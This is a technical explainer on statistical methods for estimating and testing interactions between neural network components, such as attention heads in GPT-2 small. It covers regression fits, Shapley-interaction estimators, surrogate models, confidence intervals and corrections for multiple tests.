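The constant is 0.1, each single coefficient is −0.2, and each pair's coefficient is +0.4. The pair's second difference is 0 if the third head is ablated and 0.8 if it is intact, so +0.4 is the correct average. Each single coefficient is the fitted effect of restoring one head while the other two are ablated, where the true effect is zero. This coefficient is misleading because someone who read −0.2 as an average effect would conclude that the head harms the model, but its Banzhaf value is +0.2.

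The choice of components also affects how much variance an additive fit leaves unexplained. Erramilli shows this with Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers. One program detects the letter A followed by the letter B. A fit with a column for the finished detector needs no product terms. With columns only for "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B", an additive fit explains about half of the variance, and adding their product explains all of it.

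*ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that interactions between attention heads, particularly heads in the same layer, account for more of the variation in deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a regression without product terms misses more in those layers.

Although each gap is fixed, the estimates still vary from one sample of masks to the next, because different masks bring different gaps. If the researcher decides by coin toss which components stay intact, the variance of a pair's coefficient is roughly

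Var ≈ 16 r² / (K − p)

where K is the number of masks, p is the number of fitted coefficients including the constant, and r² is the average squared gap of the best possible fit. If every mask comes with new prompts, r² also includes the prompt variance.

An estimate that reuses every run without a fit, after subtracting the average output, has a variance of 16σ²/K, where σ is the output's standard deviation across masks. Regression replaces σ with the smaller r, but its p coefficients reduce the denominator. The table compares the standard errors for all pairs among 144 heads if σ is 0.5 logits and r is 0.2.

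| Masks | Regression | Reused runs without a fit |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 15,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 20,000 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Regression is the worse method when there are barely more masks than coefficients. It becomes the better one when the number of masks, K, exceeds the number of coefficients, p, divided by the share of variance that the fit explains. That share is 84% here, so regression is better above about 12,400 masks.

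### Running each mask with its complement

Many implementations of KernelSHAP run each mask together with its complement, which swaps the intact and ablated components. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this makes KernelSHAP's Shapley values identical to those from PolySHAP with all pairs, although KernelSHAP fits no pair terms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) gives the more general reason that complements split the regression into separate problems for odd and even orders.

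When columns are coded as −1 and +1, replacing a mask with its complement flips the sign of every column. This leaves the product of two columns unchanged but flips the sign of a product of three, so a pair's column and a triple's column are uncorrelated over the two masks. Using both masks therefore stops three-way interactions from adding error to the pair estimates. In permutation sampling, also running each random ordering backwards has the same effect.

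For pairs, however, complements also raise the minimum number of runs. A mask and its complement have the same values in every pair column, so they provide only one equation for the pair coefficients. Fitting all 10,296 pairs and the constant therefore takes at least 20,594 runs, while the 144 single effects need only 288. With 50,000 runs, complements reduce the variance of the pair estimates only if interactions of even order (four, six and so on) account for less than about 37% of the average squared gap.

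### What the leverage-score guarantee covers

PolySHAP has a guarantee on how many runs are enough if the researcher draws each mask with probability proportional to its leverage score, which measures how strongly that mask can affect the fit. For KernelSHAP, this amounts to size-uniform sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues also recommend size-uniform sampling for fits with interactions, because they saw little difference between the scores.

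With d columns, an error tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ, the required number of runs is of the order

d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

For a fixed δ, the number of runs grows as d log d plus d/ε. For all pairs among 144 heads, with ε and δ both 0.1, the second term alone is about a million runs, times an unstated constant.

The guarantee is that the fitted polynomial's squared error, summed over all possible masks with the Shapley weights, is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best polynomial with the same columns. If the model has no interactions beyond those columns, the best polynomial has no error, so the fit must be exact.

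A single coefficient can be much less accurate than the predictions. With equal weights on all masks, the extra squared error of the predictions equals the sum of the coefficients' squared errors in −1/+1 coding. If r is 0.2 logits and the tolerance is 10%, one pair's second difference could be off by 0.25 logits and the guarantee would still hold. If the same total squared error were spread evenly over all the pairs, each second difference would be off by only about 0.0025 logits.

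Fits without interactions need far fewer runs. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), on the order of n log⁴ n runs are enough for KernelSHAP's error to take its simple large-sample form, or n log² n with leverage-score sampling. For 144 components, these expressions come to about 88,000 and 3,600, again without constants.

In tests on 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 input features, adding higher-order terms made PolySHAP's Shapley values more accurate. With 60 or more features, the runs could include only a small share of the possible triples, and the improvement was modest. The tests measured the accuracy of the Shapley values for single features, not the accuracy of the interaction coefficients.

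### Columns that coincide

Having more runs than columns doesn't help if the masks fail to separate two terms. Erramilli gives the simplest case, in which two components are always either both intact or both ablated, so their columns and the column of their product are all identical.

In the two-component table, this leaves only the row where both components are intact and the row where neither is, with outputs of 3.0 and 1.2. Any coefficients that add up to 1.8 fit both rows perfectly.

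| Explanation | β_A | β_B | β_AB | Prediction with only A intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Only A matters | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Both matter, no interaction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Only the interaction matters | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Repeating the same two masks would never distinguish these explanations, but one run with only A intact would. Researchers should therefore test a fit on masks they didn't use to produce it, and those masks should combine components differently. A random split of a single collection of masks is a weaker check, because two columns that coincide in the whole collection also coincide in the test set. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such a split, fitting single-head effects on 80% of its masks and testing the predictions on the other 20%.

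Masks that ablate few components cause a similar problem. The product column equals x_A + x_B − 1 in every mask that doesn't ablate both A and B, so if no mask ablates both, the regression can't estimate their interaction. With 1,000 random masks that each ablate 8 of 144 heads, about 7% of pairs would never be ablated together.

### Sparse regression and a planted test

If only a few terms matter, a researcher can fit more columns than there are runs. One common method, the Lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. Another, orthogonal matching pursuit, starts with no terms, then repeatedly adds the column that best matches the remaining error and refits all the terms chosen so far.

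Some evidence suggests that single effects of attention heads are sparse. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that zeroing as few as five heads can reduce performance on a benchmark by up to 60% while largely preserving unrelated abilities. They located such heads with few runs, in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

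*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits a Lasso to 200 masks over 1,152 heads, each ablating about 5% of the heads. It uses the fit only to rank heads, and doesn't assume that they act independently. These masks could not have measured most interactions, because about 60% of the pairs are never ablated together.

Sparse methods don't remove confusion between columns, and they can make a wrong explanation more likely to be selected. In the table of four explanations, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 3.0 for the true explanation and 1.8 for each false one. The Lasso would therefore select any of the false explanations over the true one.

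Erramilli used a simulated system of 64 components with known effects to test sparse regression on interactions. Of the 2,080 possible single and pairwise terms, only four were real. Two were single effects and two were interactions, one between components with no effect of their own and one that imitated redundancy. Each measurement pushed many components at once and recorded one output.

With 256 measurements and little noise, matching pursuit with product columns predicted new measurements almost perfectly. Every method without product columns explained less than half of the variance. More data could not have helped those methods, because they had no term for the interactions.

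Erramilli then reduced the number of measurements, aiming to explain at least 95% of the variance in new measurements and find at least 99% of the real pairs. This took 64 measurements with a weaker push and 72 with a stronger one, whereas measuring every pair separately would have taken 2,016. A standard rule of thumb for sparse recovery, 4 · log(2,080/4), gives about 25, so the number needed was nearly three times as high.

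In another test with 96 measurements, Erramilli added random noise to the outputs. The table gives the highest standard deviation of the noise at which each result still held.

| Push strength | Measurements needed with little noise | Noise limit for accurate prediction | Noise limit for finding the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 72 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The method could therefore still find the right pairs at four or five times the noise level at which its predictions stopped being accurate. Finding a pair only requires its column to match the data better than the false columns do, while prediction also requires accurate coefficients. So a regression may correctly identify which components interact but estimate the strength of their interaction poorly.

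Another test gave an irrelevant component the same pattern as a real one in the masks used for fitting. Checking the fit on independent masks ruled out the irrelevant component. Erramilli notes that a harder test would make a false pair look like a real one.

The planted system was favourable to the method because it had exactly four terms, no interactions above pairs, and components that matched the real structure. In a language model, many small interactions and the higher-order interactions missing from the regression would act as additional noise.

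### Surrogate models with residual correction

A regression with product columns is a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the network's output from the mask. Decision trees can also serve as surrogates. Each tree branches on whether individual components are intact and predicts a fixed value at the end of each path. A path can involve several components, so trees can represent high-order interactions without a product column for each.

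ProxySHAP, the method Thies and colleagues propose, usually uses XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on random masks.
2. Train the surrogate to predict the outputs.
3. Calculate the surrogate's interaction indices exactly.
4. Estimate the interactions in the surrogate's errors from the same masks, and add them to the result.

The last step, the residual correction, works because the network's output is the surrogate's prediction plus the surrogate's error, and the interaction index of a sum is the sum of the indices. Without the correction, the result describes the surrogate, which may differ from the network. For example, two components that never appear on the same path in the surrogate get an interaction of exactly zero, even if they interact in the network.

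The correction reuses every run for every interaction, as *SHAP-IQ* does, but applies the method to the surrogate's errors instead of the outputs. If a typical output is 0.5 logits and a typical error is 0.1, the variance is about 25 times smaller. The factor of 25 is approximate because the surrogate was trained on the same masks. Using separate masks for the two steps would avoid this, but Thies and colleagues got more accurate results by using the same masks for both.

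They compared ProxySHAP with other estimators on 54 datasets, covering tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both few and many runs, often by orders of magnitude. The best method had previously been ProxySPEX with few runs and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. A linear surrogate with product columns was competitive with the trees and sometimes better, but it became too slow with many features or high interaction orders.

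In many of the tabular tests, the model being explained was made of boosted trees, which may have favoured a tree surrogate. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks and other models without trees. But the benchmark attributes predictions to inputs, so it doesn't show how well trees can imitate a language model with ablated components.

The correction made pairwise estimates more accurate in small problems, and the benefit grew with the number of runs. With more features (n) or higher interaction orders (s), the noise it added could outweigh the bias it removed, because its variance grows as n^(s−1) for Shapley interactions. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, it made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

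This is why Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for problems with fewer than 30 components. For larger problems, they advise using it only if the number of runs is far above n^(s−1), which in their medium-sized tests meant more than 10,000 runs.

For pairs among 144 heads, the variance factor is 312, so with 10,000 masks and a typical surrogate error of 0.1 logits, the correction adds noise of roughly 0.018 logits to every pair. By this estimate, it improves the results overall only if the surrogate's own interactions are typically wrong by more than that.

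## Confidence intervals for interaction estimates

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. To choose the procedure, a researcher has to decide whether the prompts, the masks or both would change between repetitions. An interval that leaves out variation in either one is too narrow for conclusions that go beyond the prompts or masks in the experiment.

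### One interaction per prompt

The simplest case is a fixed background and a random sample of C prompts. The researcher runs each prompt through all four cells, computes its interaction, and treats the results as ordinary data:

mean ± t · (standard deviation) / √C

The multiplier t is close to 1.96 for large samples and larger for small ones. Suppose five prompts give interactions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 logits. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the standard error is 0.10. With five values, t is 2.78, so the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.88.

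The bootstrap doesn't need a formula for the standard error, so it is useful for a median or for the ratio of an interaction to a single effect. It draws C prompts from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn prompt must keep all four of its runs, because resampling the cells separately destroys the pairing. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small samples. With the five prompts above, the margin is about ±0.18 instead of ±0.28.

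A reader can't calculate the interaction's interval from separate intervals for the single and joint effects, because all three estimates come from the same prompts. The next table uses the earlier 100-prompt example, where the standard deviation across prompts was 0.5 for A's effect, 0.6 for B's and 0.2 for the interaction.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single effect of A | 0.050 | ±0.10 |
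| Single effect of B | 0.060 | ±0.12 |
| Joint effect | 0.081 | ±0.16 |
| Interaction, combining the three as if independent | 0.112 | ±0.22 |
| Interaction, computed for each prompt | 0.020 | ±0.04 |

The combined interval is more than five times too wide, so it would miss an interaction of 0.1 that the correct interval easily detects. The combined interval can also be too narrow. Suppose the two single effects are equal to each other on every prompt and vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the joint effect is constant. The interaction then has a standard deviation of 1.0, but assuming independence gives 0.71.

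### Intervals for sampled backgrounds

Permutation sampling gives a set of independent second differences for each pair, so the normal interval is again the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) estimates the variance of single Shapley values by dividing the sample variance of the differences by the number of differences. For a pair with 400 samples and a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is ±0.05. If the researcher also runs each ordering backwards, the two samples are not independent, so their average should count as one observation.

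The normal interval is an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds for any number of independent samples, provided that every value lies within a known range of width R:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Mε²/R²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for M gives

M = R² · ln(40) / (2ε²)

If the output lies between 0 and 1, a single component's effect lies between −1 and 1, so the width of its range, R, is 2. Estimating the effect to a precision of 0.1 takes 738 samples. The second difference for a pair lies between −2 and 2, which doubles R and quadruples the required sample size to 2,952. The last column of the table uses the normal approximation with the largest variance that the range allows.

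| Order | Range of one sample | Samples, Hoeffding | Samples, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 738 | 385 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2,952 | 1,537 |
| 3 | −4 to 4 | 11,805 | 6,147 |

The guarantee from Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.9 times as many samples as the normal approximation does at the worst-case standard deviation. Assuming the worst case increases the sample size far more than the guarantee does, since a pair with a standard deviation of 0.5 needs only 97 samples under the normal approximation. The bound also can't be applied directly to logit differences, which have no fixed range.

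The normal interval fails most visibly when every sampled value is the same. If 400 second differences are all zero, the interval has zero width, although the pair may still interact in backgrounds that the sample missed. If such backgrounds made up more than 0.75% of the total weight, a sample of 400 would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. No second difference can exceed 2 in size, so a more realistic margin is ±(0.0075 × 2), or ±0.015.

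The estimate in *SHAP-IQ* is also an average of weighted outputs, one per sampled mask, plus an exact contribution from the mask sizes for which the algorithm runs every mask. The exact part has no mask variance, so Fumagalli and colleagues estimate the variance as the sample variance of the weighted outputs divided by the number of sampled masks, K. They also prove that the error exceeds ε with probability at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the true variance of a weighted output. For 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 4.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. The wider margin holds for any distribution, but only if the researcher knows σ.

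This variance estimate is unreliable when a few masks have very large weights. In the earlier example with 144 components, a constant logit difference of 3.0 and 10,000 size-uniform masks, a mask that left only one pair intact added 3.1 to that pair's estimate. The same mask raises the pair's standard error to about 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 9 and includes zero. Checking the intervals would therefore catch false interactions that rank at the top by size. For most pairs, no such mask is sampled, so the sample variance omits the largest terms of the true variance and the reported standard error is usually well below the correct 0.53.

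With small groups of components, the ordinary bootstrap can overstate uncertainty. Ten heads have only 1,024 masks, and a researcher who has run them all has no variance left from sampling masks. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that the ordinary bootstrap would still give a nonzero variance, because it assumes independent draws. If the researcher has run 768 masks, chosen at random without repeats, the ordinary bootstrap gives a standard error about twice as large as it should be. Aanes tested two bootstraps designed for sampling without replacement. The new one, the Symmetric bootstrap, performed as well as or better than an existing method in two simulation studies of single Shapley values.

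### Intervals for regression estimates

KernelSHAP has no simple variance formula because the sampled masks affect both the outputs and the matrix that the regression inverts. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) instead fit the regression separately to several smaller batches of masks. They compute the variance of the estimates across batches, then multiply it by the batch size divided by the total number of masks. This scaling assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks, which held in their experiments on single features.

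Scaling the spread of batch estimates to get a standard error doesn't work when a regression has nearly as many coefficients as each batch has masks. Fitting all pairs among 144 heads takes 10,441 coefficients. Suppose a researcher divides 50,000 masks into four batches of 12,500, and the best possible fit typically misses the model's output by 0.2 logits. By the formula for regression on coin-toss masks, the batch method would give a standard error of about 0.009, while the correct value for the full fit is 0.004. Four batches are also too few to measure a variance well. Goldwasser and Hooker tried the method with 20 groups of 50 masks and found that it occasionally gave highly erroneous variances. They suggest that more groups might help, but each group must still have enough masks for the regression to have a unique solution.

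Covert and Lee also derive an unbiased version of KernelSHAP that uses the exact matrix instead of estimating it from the masks. Its variance has a simple formula, but its estimates are much noisier. On four datasets, it needed 24 to 1,270 times as many masks as the original to reach the same accuracy.

Bootstrapping over masks requires no extra model runs. The researcher draws masks with replacement from those already run, along with their outputs, and refits the regression to each resample. *shapr* (2025), a software package for Shapley values, uses this bootstrap to decide when to stop adding masks. If the original design paired each mask with its complement, each pair must be resampled together.

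Fitting many pairs also limits the bootstrap. On average, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original masks, and the rest are repeats. With 15,000 masks, that leaves about 9,500 different ones, fewer than the 10,441 coefficients needed to fit all pairs among 144 heads. The bootstrap therefore needs at least 16,500 masks for this fit, and many more to give a realistic variance.

Goldwasser and Hooker preferred a faster least-squares formula, which calculates the coefficients' variances from the noise in each mask's output. In their experiments, each output was an average over ten random inputs, and the formula gave roughly the same variances as the bootstrap. It leaves out the variation from drawing different masks. They argue that this variation is small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but low bias only means the estimates are right on average over many draws. When the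 outputs have no noise, as with logits and fixed replacement activations, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though another set of masks would produce different coefficients.

Robust standard errors avoid this mistake. Every regression coefficient is a weighted sum of the outputs, with a weight h_i for each mask that depends only on the design. If e_i is the gap between the output and the prediction for mask i, the robust variance is

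Var ≈ Σ h_i² e_i²

The textbook formula replaces every e_i² with the same average. This makes little difference with coin-toss masks, because all masks have about equal weight, but it matters more with milder masks. If each component stays intact 95% of the time, only 1 mask in 400 ablates both A and B, but those masks account for about 90% of the total squared weight for the pair's coefficient. If the gaps are twice as large in those masks as elsewhere, the textbook standard error is about half the correct one.

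Robust standard errors are too small when there are few masks per coefficient, because the regression partly fits the noise in the outputs, which shrinks the gaps between predicted and measured outputs. With 15,000 masks and all pairs among 144 heads, the formula above gives about 55% of the correct standard error. Dividing each squared gap by one minus the mask's leverage score largely corrects this.

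No published method appears to give confidence intervals for interaction indices estimated by regression, such as Faith-Shap or KernelSHAP-IQ. Covert and Lee, Goldwasser and Hooker, and *shapr* all deal with single features. So does *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), which gives intervals for the average size of a feature's Shapley value, or a power of it, across a dataset. The bootstrap and robust standard errors can also be applied to interactions, but a researcher should first check them on a small group of components whose exact indices are known. For KernelSHAP-IQ, each bootstrap repetition has to refit the single effects as well as the pairs, because errors in the single effects carry over to the pairs.

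### Surrogates corrected with their own training masks

ProxySHAP uses the same masks to train its surrogate and to correct the surrogate's errors, so Thies and colleagues acknowledge that their variance theorem doesn't strictly apply. The theorem assumes that the function being sampled is fixed in advance, but here the errors depend on which masks the researcher drew.

In practice, the surrogate's errors are smaller on the training masks than on new ones. If a typical error is 0.05 logits on the training masks and 0.1 on new masks, the usual formula for pairs among 144 heads gives a standard error of 0.009 with 10,000 training masks and 0.018 with 10,000 independent masks. If the surrogate reproduces every training output exactly, the correction and its standard error are both zero, however badly the surrogate predicts the outputs for other masks.

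Cross-fitting solves this by training one surrogate on half of the masks and correcting it with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that a cross-fitted estimate of a single feature's importance is approximately normal in large samples, with a variance that researchers can estimate from the data. The proof requires the fitted parts of the calculation to become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. The disadvantage of cross-fitting is that each surrogate learns from fewer masks.

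### When both prompts and masks vary

Let d(c, T) be the second difference of a pair on prompt c in background T. It can be split into four parts:

d(c, T) = θ + p_c + m_T + j_cT

Here θ is the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, the pair's index averaged over all prompts. The prompt part p_c is the index for prompt c, averaged over all backgrounds, minus θ. The mask part m_T is the index for background T, averaged over all prompts, minus θ. The joint part j_cT is whatever remains, including any run noise. p_c, m_T and j_cT average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other if the researcher draws prompts and backgrounds independently.

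Suppose the researcher measures C prompts in each of M backgrounds, which is called a crossed design. Each p_c appears in M measurements, so averaging over backgrounds doesn't reduce it, and only the number of prompts does. The same reasoning applies to m_T. The variance of the average is

Var = σ_P²/C + σ_M²/M + σ_J²/(CM)

where σ_P, σ_M and σ_J are the standard deviations of the three parts. If every prompt has its own q backgrounds instead, the variance is

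Var = σ_P²/C + (σ_M² + σ_J²)/(Cq)

The table compares designs that each use about 10,000 second differences, or 40,000 runs, with σ_P = 0.2, σ_M = 0.3 and σ_J = 0.4.

| Prompts | Backgrounds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the same 10 for every prompt | 0.095 |
| 100 | the same 100 for every prompt | 0.036 |
| 67 | the same 149 for every prompt | 0.035 |
| 100 | 100 new ones for each prompt | 0.021 |
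| 10,000 | 1 new one for each prompt | 0.005 |

The third row is the best possible crossed design, in which the ratio of prompts to backgrounds equals σ_P²/σ_M², but its standard error is still more than six times that of the last row. Researchers often use a crossed design unintentionally when they define the value function as the average logit difference over a fixed set of prompts. Covert and Lee recommend drawing a new input with every mask when estimating a feature's importance across a dataset. In their experiments, averaging over the dataset for each mask was too slow to run to convergence.

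New prompts may have an extra cost, such as one run to compute replacement activations and another for the intact output. If each prompt costs a extra runs and each background costs four, the best number of backgrounds per prompt is

q = √(a/4) · √(σ_M² + σ_J²) / σ_P

With a = 2 and the standard deviations above, q is 1.8, so the researcher should use two backgrounds per prompt. A budget of 40,000 runs then covers 4,000 prompts and gives a standard error of 0.0064. Using 50 backgrounds per prompt would cover only 198 prompts and raise the standard error to 0.015. The researcher can estimate the three standard deviations from a small crossed pilot.

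The design also determines which interval is valid. If every prompt has its own backgrounds, the researcher can average the second differences for each prompt and use the ordinary t-interval. In a crossed design, that interval leaves out the mask term. For the first row of the table, it would give a standard error of about 0.0075 instead of 0.095. The smaller figure is correct for the average over those ten backgrounds, but not for the index. A valid estimate for the index is

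s_P²/C + s_M²/M − s_J²/(CM)

where s_P² is the variance of the prompt averages, s_M² is the variance of the background averages, and s_J² is the variance that remains after subtracting both sets of averages from the data. The last term is negative because the first two each include a share of the joint variation.

### Templates and prompt contents

Researchers often build prompts with a crossed design, inserting the same names or facts into several sentence templates. Erramilli tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The experiment combined 128 pairs of names with four wordings, each in two name orders, so its 1,024 prompts contain only four independent wordings.

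The two-source formula applies here with wordings and names in place of prompts and backgrounds. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings, 0.4 between name pairs, and 0.3 for the joint part. Leaving name order aside, 4 wordings and 128 name pairs make 512 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.024, but the correct value is 0.107. Nearly all of this error comes from the wordings, so adding more names would barely reduce it.

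Erramilli's crossed bootstrap accounts for both sources. Each repetition draws four wordings and 128 name pairs with replacement, uses the same name pairs in every wording, and keeps both name orders. The intervals apply to other wordings and names, but not to other name orders.

This also gives the correct interval for the difference between two interactions. Under zero ablation, Erramilli measured how one group of attention heads interacts with two others. The interactions were 1.268 (interval 1.013 to 1.558) and 1.681 (interval 1.474 to 1.889). These intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.413 has an interval of 0.207 to 0.611, which excludes zero. Combining the two intervals as if they were independent would give a margin of about ±0.34 instead of ±0.20.

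Four wordings are still very few. There are only 35 ways to draw four from four with replacement, ignoring order, and the bootstrap underestimates the standard error between wordings by about 13%. A t-interval based on four values would also use a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96. If wordings were the only source of variation, the correct interval would be almost 1.9 times as wide as the bootstrap's. Erramilli also left out each wording in turn as a check, and the difference stayed positive every time.

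### Intervals for retrained models

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, give confidence intervals for a different kind of interaction, between the input features of a predictive model. They remove a feature by retraining the model without it, and measure how much the prediction error rises. With Δ for the rise in error, the interaction of features j and k is

iLOCO = Δ_j + Δ_k − Δ_jk

iLOCO is the sum of the single effects minus the joint effect, so it has the opposite sign to the ablation interaction. Two important features that carry nearly the same information have a strongly negative iLOCO, because removing only one has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

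The simpler of the two interval methods divides the data into a training set and a test set. Little and colleagues train four models on the training set, one with all features, one without feature j, one without feature k and one without either. They calculate the interaction in prediction error for each test example and form a normal interval from the results. The calculation is the same as for an ablation study with one interaction per prompt, except that the four cells here are separately trained models.

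The second method avoids splitting the data by training many small models, each on a random subset of the examples and features. To evaluate an example without features j and k, it averages the predictions of the models trained without that example and without those features. Little and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid in large samples if the subsets are small enough and there are enough models. However, the method works only for ensembles built this way.

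Retraining changes what an interaction estimate measures, as well as how noisy it is. Ablating a component in a trained network leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the estimate describes how the parts of that network work together. A model retrained without a feature can learn to rely on other features, so its interactions describe what a model can learn from the data.

Both methods define the true value for the training data at hand, and their intervals reflect variation between individual examples. Despite the retraining, neither interval shows how much the interaction would change with a new training set. To measure variation from training, a researcher would have to train several complete sets of models on new data or with new random seeds, and count each set as one observation. This is harder for network components than for input features, because a feature such as age is the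 same in every model, while an attention head with a given number may do a different job in each newly trained network.

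## Testing every pair at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no interaction. This is tolerable for one pair, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. If none of them interacted, about 515 would still appear significant. A researcher who tests them all needs a stricter threshold, and therefore more prompts. The last two columns of the table show the threshold and the number of prompts required under the Bonferroni correction, the simplest method.

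| Tests | Number | False positives at the 5% level if none interact | Bonferroni threshold, in standard errors | Prompts for 80% power, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among 10 heads | 45 | 2 | 3.26 | 2.1 times |
| Pairs among 144 heads | 10,296 | 515 | 4.57 | 3.7 times |
| Triples among 144 heads | 487,344 | 24,367 | 5.32 | 4.8 times |
| Pairs among 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 26,189 | 5.34 | 4.9 times |

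### Bonferroni and its cost in prompts

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. So if each of 10,296 tests has a false-positive rate of 0.05/10,296, the chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

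That rate is about 0.000005, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.57 standard errors. For 80% power, the true interaction has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, at 5.41. The constant in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to 5.41², or 29.3, so the test needs 3.7 times as many prompts.

As the number of heads increases, the number of runs grows much faster than the number of prompts. Measuring every pair of 144 heads on one prompt takes one intact run, 144 runs with a single head ablated and 10,296 runs with a pair ablated, or 10,441 in total. If interactions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, detecting an interaction of 0.1 logits with the correction takes 733 prompts and about 7.7 million runs. With 1,024 heads, it takes only 30% more prompts but 50 times as many runs per prompt, or about 500 million runs in total.

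Without the extra prompts, the correction removes most real interactions too. A single test detects an interaction of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time, but at the stricter threshold it does so only 4% of the time, and any estimate that passes is at least 60% too large.

Such small p-values also depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. With 20 prompts, using a t-test instead raises the threshold for 10,296 pairs from 4.57 to about 6.3 standard errors, and the t-test still assumes that the interaction is normally distributed across prompts.

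### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni guards against even one false positive. A researcher who expects to report hundreds of interactions may accept a few false ones, and can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are not real. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank k with 0.05k/m, finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and reports every pair up to that rank. Here is an example with five pairs:

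| Rank | p-value | BH limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.05 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so BH reports the first three pairs, including the second, whose p-value is slightly above its own limit. Bonferroni would report only the first pair.

BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the p-values are independent, or if they have a particular kind of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) works under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,296 pairs. Under both methods, the threshold depends on how many pairs pass:

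| Pairs reported, out of 10,296 | BH threshold, in standard errors | Prompts, relative to one test | BY threshold, in standard errors | Prompts, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 | 3.7 times | 5.03 | 4.4 times |
| 100 | 3.49 | 2.4 times | 4.06 | 3.1 times |
| 1,000 | 2.82 | 1.7 times | 3.48 | 2.4 times |

Benjamini-Hochberg is never stricter than Bonferroni, and it needs far fewer prompts if many pairs interact. Benjamini-Yekutieli is stricter than Bonferroni unless at least ten pairs pass.

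Both procedures need the p-values of all the tests, including the nonsignificant ones. Suppose a researcher tests 10,296 pairs that don't interact, keeps the 515 with p-values below 0.05, and applies BH to those alone. The limit at the last rank is 0.05, so BH labels all 515 as significant.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies BH in this way to its 30 headline rejections, leaving out tests that had already failed, and all 30 pass. The omission probably does little harm here, because every p-value is below 0.001 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. The paper calls the check a weak sieve. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes the failures when it corrects all 18 combinations of six models and three types of intervention, and 14 remain significant.

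### Errors that pairs share

The p-values of different pairs are rarely independent, because all pairs share the intact run, and pairs with a common component also share the run that ablates only that component. If run noise is the only source of error and each run happens once per prompt, the interaction estimates of two pairs have a correlation of 1/2 when the pairs share a component and 1/4 when they don't.

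These correlations make the number of false positives vary much more between experiments, but don't change its expected value. Suppose noise raises the average of the intact runs by two of its own standard errors. Every interaction estimate then falls by one standard error, and about 1,380 of the 10,296 pairs appear significant at the 5% level even if none interact. If the intact average is exactly right, about 240 do.

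Repeating the shared runs reduces both noise and the correlation between pairs, with little extra computation. With ten repetitions of the intact run and of each single ablation, a prompt needs 12.5% more runs. The variance from run noise then falls from 4τ² to 1.3τ² for every pair, where τ² is the variance of one run, and the typical correlation between pairs falls from 0.26 to 0.08.

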